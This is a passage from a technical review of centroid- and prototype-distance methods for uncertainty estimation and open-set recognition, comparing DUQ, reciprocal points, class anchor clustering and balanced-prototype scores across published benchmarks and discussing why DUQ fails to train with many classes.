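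The new network improved every figure, but this does not show that a guaranteed lower bound prevents collapse, because Kinoshita and Toyoizumi set $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 3$ for this experiment. This made the guaranteed minimum sensitivity zero, so only the upper limit applied. Both networks also did worse than the original convolutional DUQ, which had reached 92.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.948 against digits without any penalty. The built-in bounds also require the network to solve a small optimisation problem for every input. Even with an efficient way of computing gradients, one iteration takes roughly ten times as much computation as in an ordinary feedforward network.

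## Prototype distance in open-set recognition, 2020 to 2026

Van Amersfoort and colleagues added a gradient penalty to DUQ to keep it from mapping unfamiliar inputs onto class centroids. Open-set researchers worked on the same problem by arranging the known classes in feature space so that unknown classes would fall elsewhere. Two such methods, reciprocal points and class anchor clustering, did well on the standard tests. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) then found in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* that a carefully trained softmax network did about as well.

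### Reciprocal points

A reciprocal point stands for everything outside a class. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*. The reciprocal point of "cat" represents dogs, trucks and anything else that isn't a cat, so an image is probably a cat if its features are far from that point. With one reciprocal point $p_k$ per class, the probability of class $k$ is

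$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\gamma\|f(x)-p_k\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\|f(x)-p_j\|^2}}$$

This is the formula of convolutional prototype learning with the sign of the exponent reversed. The squared length of the feature vector still cancels, which leaves an ordinary linear softmax head with weights $-2\gamma p_k$. The classification loss alone therefore lets features drift outwards without limit. A further term for the correct class $y$ holds them in place:

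$$\lambda\left(\|f(x)-p_y\|^2 - R_y\right)^2$$

The network learns $R_y$ along with the points, and the term keeps the examples of each class on a shell around its reciprocal point.

In an example with a single feature, the reciprocal point of class A is at −1, that of class B is at +1, and $R = 4$ for both. Examples of A settle near +1 and examples of B near −1. Chen, Qiao and colleagues expected unknown inputs to land between the known classes, close to the reciprocal points, so they rejected an input unless it was far enough from at least one of those points. An input at 0 has a squared distance of only 1 from both points, and a threshold of 3 rejects it. However, training keeps only known examples near a set distance from their class's reciprocal point, so an unknown input could land at 10. Its squared distance from class A's reciprocal point would be 121, and the rule would accept it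 as a very good example of A.

On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, reciprocal points achieved an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.58 for a softmax baseline.

### Class anchor clustering

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, went back to points that stand for the classes themselves but fixed them before training, as LeNet-5 had done. The network has one output per known class. The anchor of class $k$ is $\alpha e_k$, a list with $\alpha = 10$ in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, so every pair of anchors is 14.1 apart. With $d_k$ as the distance from the outputs to anchor $k$, the loss is

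$$-\log\frac{e^{-d_y}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}} + \lambda\, d_y$$

The first term is a cross-entropy over plain distances. The second pulls each example towards its anchor, much as center loss does. After training, Miller and colleagues replace each anchor with the mean output of the correctly classified training examples, and they reject an input if the following score is too high:

$$s(x) = \min_k\; d_k\left(1-\frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}\right)$$

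The factor $d_k$ is an absolute distance, and the bracket measures how much closer the other classes are by comparison. For ten classes whose means sit exactly on the anchors, the score behaves as follows:

| Position of the input | Distance to nearest anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On an anchor | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway between two anchors | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| At the origin | 10 | 9.0 |
| Ten units beyond an anchor, away from the origin | 10 | 0.0004 |

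The last two inputs are equally far from the nearest anchor, but only the one at the origin gets a high score. The other is much closer to one class than to the rest, so the bracket is nearly zero and the product is small despite the distance. The score, like reciprocal points, depends on unknown inputs landing in the middle.

Unknown objects may often produce small outputs because they probably contain fewer of the patterns that the network has learned to respond to. Class anchor clustering raised AUROC on Tiny ImageNet by 15.2% over earlier distance-based methods without losing classification accuracy. Fixed anchors also did better than learned class points, particularly when there were many classes.

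Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Unknown Class Discovery of Hyperspectral Images with Prototype Learning and Clustering*, label land cover in aerial images using the same scaled anchors and cross-entropy, but add one anchor for all unknown inputs. Unlike the method of Miller and colleagues, theirs requires training examples of unknown classes.

### The closed-set objection

Vaze and colleagues compared many networks and found that those more accurate on the known classes also tended to have a higher open-set AUROC. They improved an ordinary softmax network by training it longer, with stronger distortions of the training images and better-chosen settings. They also changed the rejection score from the top softmax probability to the largest logit (a class's score before the softmax).

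On Tiny ImageNet, improved training raised the softmax network's AUROC from 0.577 to 0.830. Vaze and colleagues trained the strongest successor to the reciprocal points method the same way, and it reached 0.825. Much of the newer methods' earlier advantage over softmax had evidently come from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline.

The largest logit keeps some information that the softmax discards. Class scores of 12 and 2 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and −8, but the largest logit is 12 in the first case and 2 in the second. It can therefore detect an input to which the network responds weakly, as does the class anchor clustering score. The largest logit doesn't measure distance from the known data, because an input far beyond a class can have a huge logit.

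Later results limit the objection, partly because the largest logit does not always beat softmax. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) compared the two scores using a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels. The largest logit had a higher AUROC than softmax on a difficult version of ImageNet (0.899 against 0.846), but a lower one on bird species (0.836 against 0.852) and aircraft models (0.565 against 0.648). These results do not directly contradict those of Vaze and colleagues, who trained the whole network.

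Class means can also supplement a trained softmax classifier. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) turn the inverse distances to the class means into probabilities and score how well these agree with the classifier's own. For an input far from every mean, all the inverse distances approach zero and the probabilities become equal, which brings the agreement score to zero. The score therefore keeps information about absolute distance that a softmax over squared distances loses.

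They trained one classifier on African animals and another on animals found in Sweden, and used mostly African species as the unknowns for both. Using the agreement score instead of top softmax probability raised AUROC from 0.931 to 0.934 for the African classifier and from 0.912 to 0.954 for the Swedish one. Other scores did better on each dataset, but no single score was best on both.

The correlation with accuracy is also of little use for predicting how changing the loss or the number of prototypes will affect rejection. In recent experiments on speech and network traffic, such changes moved rejection in the opposite direction from accuracy or class separation.

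### A theory of balanced prototypes

Some open-set methods fix their prototypes at the corners of a regular simplex, an arrangement in which all points are equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle or a tetrahedron. Late in ordinary softmax training, the class means tend towards this arrangement anyway. Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, analyse a rejection score used with such prototypes:

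$$U(z) = \frac{d_{\min}(z)}{\mu(z)}$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector, $d_{\min}$ is its distance to the nearest prototype, and $\mu$ is its average distance to all the others. The classifier accepts an input if $U \le \theta$. Like relative similarity in learning vector quantization, the score needs no length scale. It is 0 on a prototype, 1 at the centre of the simplex, and close to 1 far from all the prototypes. An input halfway between two of ten prototypes scores 0.61, so $\theta$ must be lower than that to reject ties between two classes.

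Any threshold below 1 gives a bounded accepted region, whatever the positions of the prototypes. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose the nearest prototype is at distance $r$ and its average distance to the other prototypes is $A$. The input's average distance to those others is then at most $r + A$, so $U \ge r/(r+A)$, and accepting the input requires

$$r \le \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,A$$

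With $\theta = 0.2$, every accepted input lies within $A/4$ of a prototype. The theorem also guarantees that the classifier accepts every input within $A/6$ of a prototype, as long as that is less than halfway to the next one.

A regular simplex with $C$ corners needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, and a network may have fewer features than that. Sharma and Mourya therefore also consider balanced prototypes, which all have the same length $R$ and add up to zero. A regular polygon satisfies both conditions, so balanced prototypes exist for three or more classes in any space with at least two dimensions. If the score uses squared distances, the accepted region for balanced prototypes is exactly a set of $C$ balls centred slightly beyond the prototypes. When there are too few dimensions for a simplex, the prototypes are not all equally far apart, but the accepted region is still bounded.

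The theorem about unknown inputs needs a much stronger assumption. It rescales every feature vector to length $R$ and assumes that the features of unknown inputs point in all directions equally often. The share of unknowns that the classifier accepts is then at most

$$C\,e^{-(d-1)t^2/2}, \qquad t = \frac{1-\theta^2}{1+\theta^2/(C-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. For eight classes and $\theta = 0.5$, 27 features are enough to bring this below 1%. In a simulation with evenly spread unknowns, four classes and $\theta = 0.2$, the classifier accepted 10.5% of the unknowns with three features, 0.9% with five, and none of 5000 with eight.

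There is no reason to expect a trained extractor to spread unknown inputs evenly. Sharma and Mourya add a term $C\delta$ to their bound to account for this, where $\delta$ measures how far the directions depart from an even spread. With ten classes and $\delta = 0.05$, this term adds 0.5, which leaves the bound nearly uninformative. They acknowledge that learned features can line up with the prototypes, and the theorem gives no guarantee in the extreme case of feature collapse.

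### What the tests of balanced prototypes found

Sharma and Mourya trained ResNet-18 networks with eight features on two kinds of medical image and on splits of the CIFAR photographs. They compared eleven rejection scores on the same trained features, using five splits per dataset. The table gives AUROC values.

| Known and unknown classes | Ratio score, learned prototypes | Best score, same features | Best score, softmax-trained network |
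|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 10 from CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 50 from CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 80 and 20 from CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 4 and 4 types of blood cell | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 6 and 3 types of colon tissue | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Picking the best of eleven scores after seeing the results favours the alternatives, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of 19 to 21 points on the photographs. In the top row, the best score on the prototype features was the distance to the nearest training examples. The unknown photographs must often have had few training examples near them, and the ratio score did not reflect this, probably because the classes did not form round clusters around their prototypes.

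The colon images are an exception. The best result on them came from a network trained with softmax and scored by the ratio of distances to class means. For blood cells, a fixed simplex with nearest-neighbour distances reached 0.874 and softmax reached 0.871, but both varied by about 0.1 between splits.

A bounded region does not guarantee accurate classification. In the test with 80 classes in eight dimensions, fixed balanced prototypes classified only 35.4% of the known images correctly, compared with 61.0% for softmax, because the prototypes were too crowded. Letting the prototypes move during training raised accuracy to 61.1%. Sharma and Mourya present the ratio score as a tool for analysis and do not claim it is the best detector.

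### Unknown applications in encrypted traffic

Distance did better in a study of network traffic. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a network to identify the application behind encrypted traffic from the sizes and timing of its packets. They held out three applications, including Microsoft Teams, and measured what share of their traffic the classifier accepted when it accepted 95% of the known traffic. In their summary, this share is 0.34 for prototype distance and 0.61 for softmax. Their more detailed comparison, averaged over 15 runs, gives a smaller gap:

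| Rejection score | AUROC | Unknown traffic accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.855 | 0.559 |
| Energy | 0.896 | 0.361 |
| Nearest prototype | 0.929 | 0.359 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 | 0.328 |

All four scores use the same trained features, so the differences come from the scores alone. The prototype score compares angles, so it ignores the length of the feature vector. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from a class mean, adjusted for how much they normally vary in each direction.

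The energy score, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, uses no prototypes but accepts the same share of unknown traffic as the prototype score. Much of the improvement at this threshold may therefore come from avoiding the softmax normalisation, as with the largest logit, rather than from using distance. The prototype score still has a somewhat higher AUROC, though the values vary considerably between runs.

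Sharma and colleagues had expected the good rejection results to come from their training method, which included several terms to pull examples of one class together and push different classes apart. In a test planned in advance, they removed all of these terms, and rejection improved. The share of unknown traffic accepted fell from 0.341 to 0.252, and AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.949. Measuring distance was useful in this experiment, but training the features specifically for it made rejection worse.

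### More prototypes for synthetic speech

In *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) identify which speech generator produced a recording. Each prototype represents a small patch of a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. They trained on 44 families of generators and tested rejection on 11 newer ones.

| | Three prototypes per class | Six prototypes per class |
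|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known generators | 99.27% | 99.65% |
| AUROC for unknown generators | 0.898 | 0.838 |
| Unknown recordings accepted | 31.2% | 32.8% |

Extra prototypes improved accuracy slightly but made rejection worse, whereas Vaze and colleagues had found that rejection tends to improve with accuracy. AUROC dropped substantially, but the shares of inputs accepted at the chosen thresholds were nearly equal. With only one comparison, the differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

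The experiment is also a poor test of distance rejection, because the rejection score is the gap between an input's similarities to its two closest classes. Negroni and colleagues chose this score after finding that similarity to the nearest prototype worked much less well. The gap score fails when an unknown generator clearly resembles one known generator. The network assigned 99.7% of the recordings from the unseen generator Veena to the known generator Orpheus, and rejected only 2.4% of them. Veena and Orpheus are both built on the same 3-billion-parameter Llama language model.

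### Unknown classes that look like known ones

Birds and aircraft are difficult for the same reason, because an unknown class may differ from a known one in only a few details. Chen, Xiao and Fang found that on bird species, a softmax threshold accepted as known 16.3% of all unknown images, but 44.2% of those the classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence.

On aircraft images, replacing ResNet-50 features with better ones from DINOv2 raised the share of known images that the system both accepted and labelled correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%, but it also raised the share of confident unknowns accepted from 48.4% to 86.9%. Selecting images by softmax confidence puts a softmax threshold at a disadvantage, because the threshold accepts the most confident inputs by definition. The result shows that an accurate classifier can still make confident mistakes, but it doesn't show that accuracy and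 AUROC are unrelated.

Chen and colleagues propose accepting an image only if there is enough evidence for its predicted class. Their method checks the distance to that class's nearest training examples, whether another class is nearly as close, which labels the neighbouring examples have, and how much closer the class mean is than the next closest one. They take the weakest of these four results and combine it with a residual, which measures how far the image's features lie outside the subspace that training images mostly occupy. ViM, an older score, combines the same kind of residual with the logits.

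The table compares the methods at thresholds where each rejects the same share of known images. Each cell gives the share of all unknown images that the method accepts, then the share it accepts of those classified with high confidence.

| Score | Birds | Aircraft | Difficult ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 9.7%, 26.1% | 11.6%, 32.6% | 24.1%, 84.7% |
| Largest logit | 13.7%, 33.1% | 18.3%, 47.2% | 13.9%, 44.7% |
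| ViM | 12.9%, 24.6% | 7.8%, 9.7% | 11.6%, 36.0% |
| Class evidence and residual | 11.6%, 19.8% | 8.8%, 7.1% | 12.7%, 33.6% |

The new method accepts the fewest confident unknowns on every dataset. Over all unknown images, softmax does better than the new method on birds, and ViM does better on the other two datasets. The thresholds also reject 41% of the known birds and 70% of the known aircraft, which few users would tolerate.

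Checking the distance to the predicted class's own examples helps reject unknown images. On aircraft, the four class checks without the residual accepted 24.1% of the confident unknowns. Without the distance check, the figure was 61.9%, although that version also rejected slightly fewer known images. Chen and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate unknown images whose features fully overlap with a known class's.

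### Why separating the known classes can make rejection worse

Training for accuracy pushes the known classes apart, and Sharma and colleagues argue that this leaves less room for unknown inputs. Suppose features lie on a sphere and the classifier accepts any input that falls in a small cap around a prototype. If two caps overlap, moving them apart increases the total area they cover, so an unknown input is more likely to land in one of them. Adding prototypes also covers more of the sphere unless the caps shrink. Negroni and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results with six prototypes but do not test it.

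Sharma and Mourya simulated four classes in three dimensions, where each cap covers about 2.6% of the sphere. The four separate caps together cover 10.5%, which matches the share of unknowns that the classifier accepted. If all four prototypes were in the same place, the classifier would accept only about 2.6% of unknowns, but it could no longer tell the classes apart.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in five versions of their traffic network. The versions with greater class separation had a lower AUROC for unknown applications (correlation −0.88), but five networks are very few, and they differed in other ways too. Separation was measured as the average similarity within classes minus the average similarity between classes, so it rises both when classes move apart and when each class becomes tighter. Tighter classes need smaller caps, which should leave more room for unknown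 inputs.

The amount of room cannot fully explain this, because their network has 256 features. In that many dimensions, a cap of all directions within 60° of a prototype covers less than $10^{-13}$ of the sphere. A few dozen such caps would leave almost all of the sphere empty, however far apart they were. If unknown traffic often falls inside these caps, the extractor must be mapping it there.

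Feature collapse could have this effect. An extractor needs only nine dimensions to place ten classes at equal distances. If it discards everything else, an unknown input also ends up in or near those nine dimensions, where the known classes fill a much larger share of the space. If so, crowding and feature collapse are closely related, and adding features would help only if they carry information about unknown inputs. None of these experiments tested this directly.

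A different approach leaves similar classes close together. *Class Geometry as Supervision for Sample-Efficient Open-World Detection* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that makes the distances between prototypes match how different the classes look. The system finds objects in images and marks an object as unknown if it is too far from the nearest prototype. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the added loss helped the system find more unknown objects, but it detected known ones less well. Randomly chosen target distances also sometimes helped to separate new classes, so the benefit may not come entirely from matching how the classes look.

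## Independent tests of centroid distance, 2020 to 2026

A classifier can mislabel a familiar input, such as a photograph of a cat that looks like a dog. Tests with unknown classes do not measure whether a rejection score catches such mistakes. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* tested whether DUQ and several other methods catch them, using photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. DUQ separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than an ordinary softmax network did.

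### Why a distance can miss mistakes

DUQ's score is the largest kernel value, regardless of the second largest. Suppose an odd photograph of a dog has a kernel value of 0.6 for "dog" and almost nothing for the other classes, while a second photograph has 0.7 for "cat" and 0.65 for "dog". The second photograph gets the higher confidence score, although its top two classes are nearly tied. DUQ's loss discourages such pairs of values on the training images, but new images can still produce them. Distance to the nearest prototype also predicted errors poorly in Fischer and colleagues' earlier tests of learning vector quantization.

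A score can also detect unfamiliar images well but fail to identify a network's mistakes. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* tests a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a network and is trained on examples of damaged images. On ImageNet, it was the best of 18 methods at detecting damage of the same severity as in its training examples. Among undamaged images, its scores did not distinguish the network's right answers from its wrong ones.

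### Damaged photographs

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* trained every method on clean CIFAR-10 images with the same type of feature extractor. The tests used 15 kinds of image damage, including motion blur, fog and snow, each at five strengths. For each kind, the paper pooled the clean images with the damaged images at all five strengths and computed the AUROC for detecting wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. It then averaged the AUROC over the 15 kinds and five training runs.

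They also introduced a second measure, the relative area under the lift curve. It sorts the answers from most to least certain, computes the accuracy of the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and divides each by the overall accuracy. Subtracting 1 from the average of these ratios gives a score that averages 0 for a random order, and dividing by the score for a perfect order makes the best possible result 1. If three of four answers are right and the wrong one comes last, the ratios are 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 1, which gives 0.25 before the final division. If the wrong answer comes third, the score is 0.14 before the division and 0.56 after it. If it comes first, the score is negative. The measure therefore penalizes mistakes more when they are made with great certainty.

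| Method | Accuracy on clean images | AUROC for errors | Relative lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density (Mukhoti and colleagues) | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 |
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 |
| Dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 |

Dropout, in this table, means running one network several times with random units switched off and measuring how much its predictions vary.

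DUQ scored slightly below softmax entropy on AUROC and well below it on lift, although the design should have favoured distance. Heavily damaged images are mislabelled more often, so even a score that measured only the damage would beat chance on the pooled images. The larger gap on lift suggests that DUQ made some of its mistakes with very high kernel values.

DUQ's speed partly makes up for its weaker results compared with the two best methods. It took 0.35 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.17 for ten runs of the dropout network. But the softmax network, the simplest alternative, was about as fast as DUQ, at 0.36 milliseconds.

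The paper's explanation is that features contain much information unrelated to whether the label is right, so a score based only on an input's position in feature space predicts correctness poorly. SNGP, whose score comes from its class predictions, was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy consistently. Feature density did worst. In a driving simulator with fading light and increasingly heavy rain, its AUROC for detecting errors fell to 0.467, below chance, while softmax reached 0.854. DUQ did not train successfully on that task. The comparison is a little unfair to Mukhoti and colleagues, who use density only to detect novelty and keep softmax entropy for ambiguous inputs.

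### DUQ without its gradient penalty

This comparison tested DUQ without its gradient penalty. The researchers chose each method's settings by the loss on held-out images, and for DUQ this gave a penalty weight of zero. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had used a weight of 0.5.

The results on unfamiliar images are consistent with this difference. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.843 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. This is close to the 0.861 that van Amersfoort and colleagues reported without the penalty and well below the 0.927 they reported with it. The ensemble scored 0.937 and dropout 0.885.

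An experiment on MNIST suggests that the penalty would have made DUQ worse at finding its mistakes. The researchers trained small fully connected networks with penalties of different strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. The correlation between the strength of DUQ's penalty and its relative lift was −0.83, so stronger penalties went with a worse ranking of errors.

That correlation is less serious than it looks, because it measures how consistently the ranking got worse, not by how much. The change could be very small, and the paper's appendix describes methods of this type as hardly affected by the strength of their constraint. Rotated digits are also a strange test of error detection, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and a network that confidently labels it 9 has made an understandable mistake. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues had chosen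 a substantial penalty because the model trained with it ranked errors well.

DUQ reached 86.0% accuracy here, whereas van Amersfoort and colleagues had reached 93.2% with the penalty and 94.2% without it. The backbones may have differed, because the original experiment used ResNet-18, while the later paper lists ResNet-50 in its main text and ResNet-18 in its appendix. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the training procedure that all the methods shared, since the softmax network also reached only 88.2%, compared with 94.1% in the original experiment. The appendix lists flips and changes in brightness and contrast for the CIFAR-10 training images, but no random crops, which could be one cause. The comparison between methods is still informative, but it tested a DUQ network that made more than twice as many mistakes as the original.

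### Nineteen methods and two datasets

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* gave DUQ a stronger network, a Wide-ResNet, and chose each method's settings by its AUROC for detecting errors on held-out CIFAR-10 images. This suits the task much better than choosing them by the loss. The researchers trained each of 19 methods with five random seeds.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, most methods came within 0.02 of an ordinary softmax network's AUROC for detecting errors, and the best reached about 0.95. Methods that average over several predictions tended to do better than single-pass methods such as DUQ, which need less computation. The researchers also discarded the least certain answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. Every method except the Mahalanobis detector scored above 0.99. When nearly every method scores this high, a radial output layer cannot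 improve much on softmax.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on ImageNet, without DUQ, which had run into memory and stability problems there. They ranked the methods on both datasets and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings |
|---|---|
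| Telling right from wrong answers | 0.52 |
| Telling clean from damaged images | 0.37 |
| Classification accuracy | 0.22 |
| Matching the disagreement among human labellers | 0.08 |

The correlation was 0.5 or lower on nine of 13 measures, and a different method came first on nine of them. Part of this must be noise, since small random differences in training can reorder the methods if most lie within 0.02 of each other. The same noise is an equally strong reason to distrust a ranking from CIFAR-10 alone, and nearly all the evidence about DUQ comes from datasets of that size or smaller.

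Damage to the images also affected the scores differently on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, as the damage increased, the methods became worse at finding errors about as fast as the classifier lost accuracy. On ImageNet, their AUROC for errors stayed almost constant while accuracy fell below 25%. The weak results on damaged CIFAR-10 images may therefore not carry over to larger datasets. Either dataset size or pretraining could explain the difference, because the ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights and the CIFAR-10 networks started from scratch.

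### Adding centroid distance to softmax confidence

Distance might still be useful as a second signal beside softmax confidence. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this on a ResNet-18 trained with softmax on CIFAR-10, using a single random seed. The network mislabelled 708 of the 10,000 test images.

Gogulapati set aside 1000 images to compute the centroids, rescaled each of the 512 features to a common spread, and averaged the features of the correctly labelled images in each class. The distance score was the root mean square distance from an image to the centroid of its predicted class. A logistic regression fitted on another 1000 images combined the scores into an estimated probability of error.

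| Score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.9230 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.9233 |
| Probability and entropy | 0.9235 |
| Probability, entropy and distance | 0.8814 |
| Distance alone | 0.8224 |

Distance carries some information about errors, since 0.82 is far above chance, but adding it made the combined score worse. This can happen because logistic regression maximises the likelihood of the labels it is fitted to, rather than the accuracy with which it ranks new images. The fitting set also contained only 76 errors. If the softmax signals stay the same, the fitted model multiplies an image's estimated odds of error by almost six when its distance from its centroid is three standard deviations above average. An unusual photograph that was labelled correctly can therefore be ranked as more likely to be an error than one that was mislabelled.

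Gogulapati also measured how many answers a user could accept under a statistical guarantee. The aim was to choose thresholds for which, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of accepted answers would be wrong in the long run. The experiment considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of calibration images, so each one could use only 0.05/315, or about 0.00016, of the permitted risk of failure. If a rule accepts $m$ calibration images without an error, the upper limit $U$ on its true error rate satisfies

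$$(1-U)^m = 0.00016$$

For $U$ to be 5% or less, $m$ must be at least 171 with no errors, or 220 with one. With only 250 calibration images, a score can meet the 5% target only if it ranks nearly all the mistakes among the most uncertain images. Neither distance nor the three-part combination met the target.

With 1000 calibration images, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. Entropy combined with distance accepted 80.6%, with 2.21% wrong. If a person checked every refused image, the combination would give them 421 more images to check than entropy alone, and would still let through about four more errors.

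These results are for centroids computed after softmax training. Mandelbaum and Weinshall also found that distance did worse than entropy on an ordinary network, but it did better once they trained the features with a distance loss. Gogulapati did not train the features that way, and used only undamaged images from the known classes, where distance is least useful.

### Small training sets

Valdenegro-Toro (2021) gave the most favourable independent assessment of DUQ in *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*. He trained small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with between one and 5000 images per class, five times at each size. A classifier trained on one image per class should have very low confidence. DUQ had the lowest confidence of the methods when images were scarce, and its confidence rose as the training set grew. Its accuracy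 was similar to that of the other methods. Valdenegro-Toro concluded that DUQ provides "excellent epistemic uncertainty quantification".

Low confidence is the right response to a tiny training set, but it is weak evidence that the score is accurate, because a smaller length scale would also lower every kernel value. A better check is calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. DUQ's calibration error was erratic at some training set sizes, particularly below 50 images per class. Ensembles and a method that treats the last layer's weights as random were the best calibrated.

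All the methods became better at telling test images from foreign ones as the training set grew. When foreign images were compared with the training images instead, most methods did well with few training images and got worse as more were added, but DUQ improved. DUQ may have been uncertain even about the images it had trained on.

Valdenegro-Toro also dropped DUQ's moving averages, which he found did not converge with so few images. He learned the centroids by gradient descent instead, which turns them into prototypes. By a rough calculation, the moving averages may have had too few updates to converge. With one image in each of ten classes, the whole training set fits into a single batch, so 100 passes give each centroid only 100 updates. At $\gamma = 0.999$, its random starting position would still have about 90% of the weight at the end. The favourable result therefore supports the radial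 output and its loss, but is little evidence for or against the centroid rule that van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced.

### A neutron-scattering experiment

Scientists often train a network on simulations because labelled measurements are scarce, then apply it to real data. The network may be very accurate on held-out simulations and still fail on real measurements if the simulations leave something out. Butler, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable, calibrated neural networks for analysis and understanding of inelastic neutron scattering*, used DUQ to look for this kind of failure.

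Butler and colleagues' problem was to decide which of two models describes the magnetic forces between manganese atoms in a crystal. When neutrons scatter off the crystal, the energy they exchange with it depends on those forces. In the Goodenough model, the atoms form zigzag chains with equal coupling between neighbours. In the dimer model, neighbouring atoms in a chain pair up. The two models can produce very similar spectra. An earlier analysis by conventional methods had established that the Goodenough model fits better, so the researchers knew the right answer.

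They simulated 3322 spectra for each model and arranged each spectrum as a grey image of 240 by 400 pixels. An ordinary convolutional network classified more than 96% of the held-out simulations correctly. They made the training data with two methods. The accurate method reproduced the instrument's blurring in detail and took about an hour of processor time per spectrum. The approximate method took ten minutes but left the spectra too sharp.

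The decisive test was the real measurement. They also made a fake spectrum by stitching together measurements of several other materials.

| Input | Training simulations | Ordinary scores (dimer, Goodenough) | DUQ kernel values (dimer, Goodenough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real measurement | Approximate | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.73, 0.49 |
| Real measurement | Accurate | 0.012, 0.988 | 0.05, 0.99 |
| Stitched fake | Accurate | – | 0.35, 0.85 |

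With the approximate simulations, both networks chose the wrong model. The ordinary network did so with near-certainty, while DUQ's kernel values were far from the values near 0 and 1 that it gave its training spectra. A physicist would want a rejection score to give this warning, because it points to a fault in the simulation that accuracy on held-out simulations could not reveal.

Butler and colleagues treat two close kernel values as the sign of an unfamiliar spectrum. A familiar spectrum that fits both models could also produce close values, but their sum may help to separate the cases. Given DUQ's loss, a familiar but ambiguous spectrum should get about 0.5 for each model, a sum of 1. The sums are 1.22 and 1.20 for the two suspect cases and 1.04 for the correctly classified measurement. Gao and Zeng's results on house numbers also suggest that unfamiliar inputs can be near several centroids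 at once.

Three cases are too few to establish such a rule, or to show that DUQ is reliable for this task. A threshold of 0.9 on the largest kernel value would reject both suspect spectra and accept the good one, but a threshold of 0.8 would accept the fake, and Butler and colleagues had no set of unfamiliar spectra for choosing between the two thresholds. They also did not run an ensemble on the same measurement, so it is unknown whether a few ordinary networks trained on the approximate simulations would have disagreed and thus given the same warning.

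## Training instability and large numbers of classes, 2021 to 2026

Most of the good results for DUQ come from datasets with ten classes or fewer. Researchers who tried it with 100 or 1000 classes, or with a label for every pixel, repeatedly failed to train it. Some blame the moving centroids, some blame the gradient penalty, and others ran into memory limits. Nobody has isolated any of these causes by experiment, but some arithmetic shows which are plausible.

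### The reported failures

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* reports that DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100. That dataset has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 training images per class. The paper attributes the failure to the centroids becoming very noisy with so many classes and so few examples of each. DUQ also failed in the paper's experiments on semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene.

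*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* describes applying DUQ with a ResNet-50 to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At first, the researchers could not get a model of reasonable quality on either dataset. They blamed the gradient penalty, replaced it with spectral normalization, and eventually succeeded.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* left DUQ out of its ImageNet comparison because of "memory and stability issues", while the other 18 methods ran. The networks in that comparison started from pretrained weights, which were evidently not enough to make DUQ stable.

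### How noisy the centroids are

If a batch holds $B$ images from $C$ equally common classes, a given class is missing from it with probability $(1-1/C)^B$. That is 28% for 100 classes and batches of 128, and 77% for 1000 classes and batches of 256. These figures look alarming, but a DUQ centroid simply stays where it is when its class is absent. The noise depends on how many examples the moving average effectively covers, which is about

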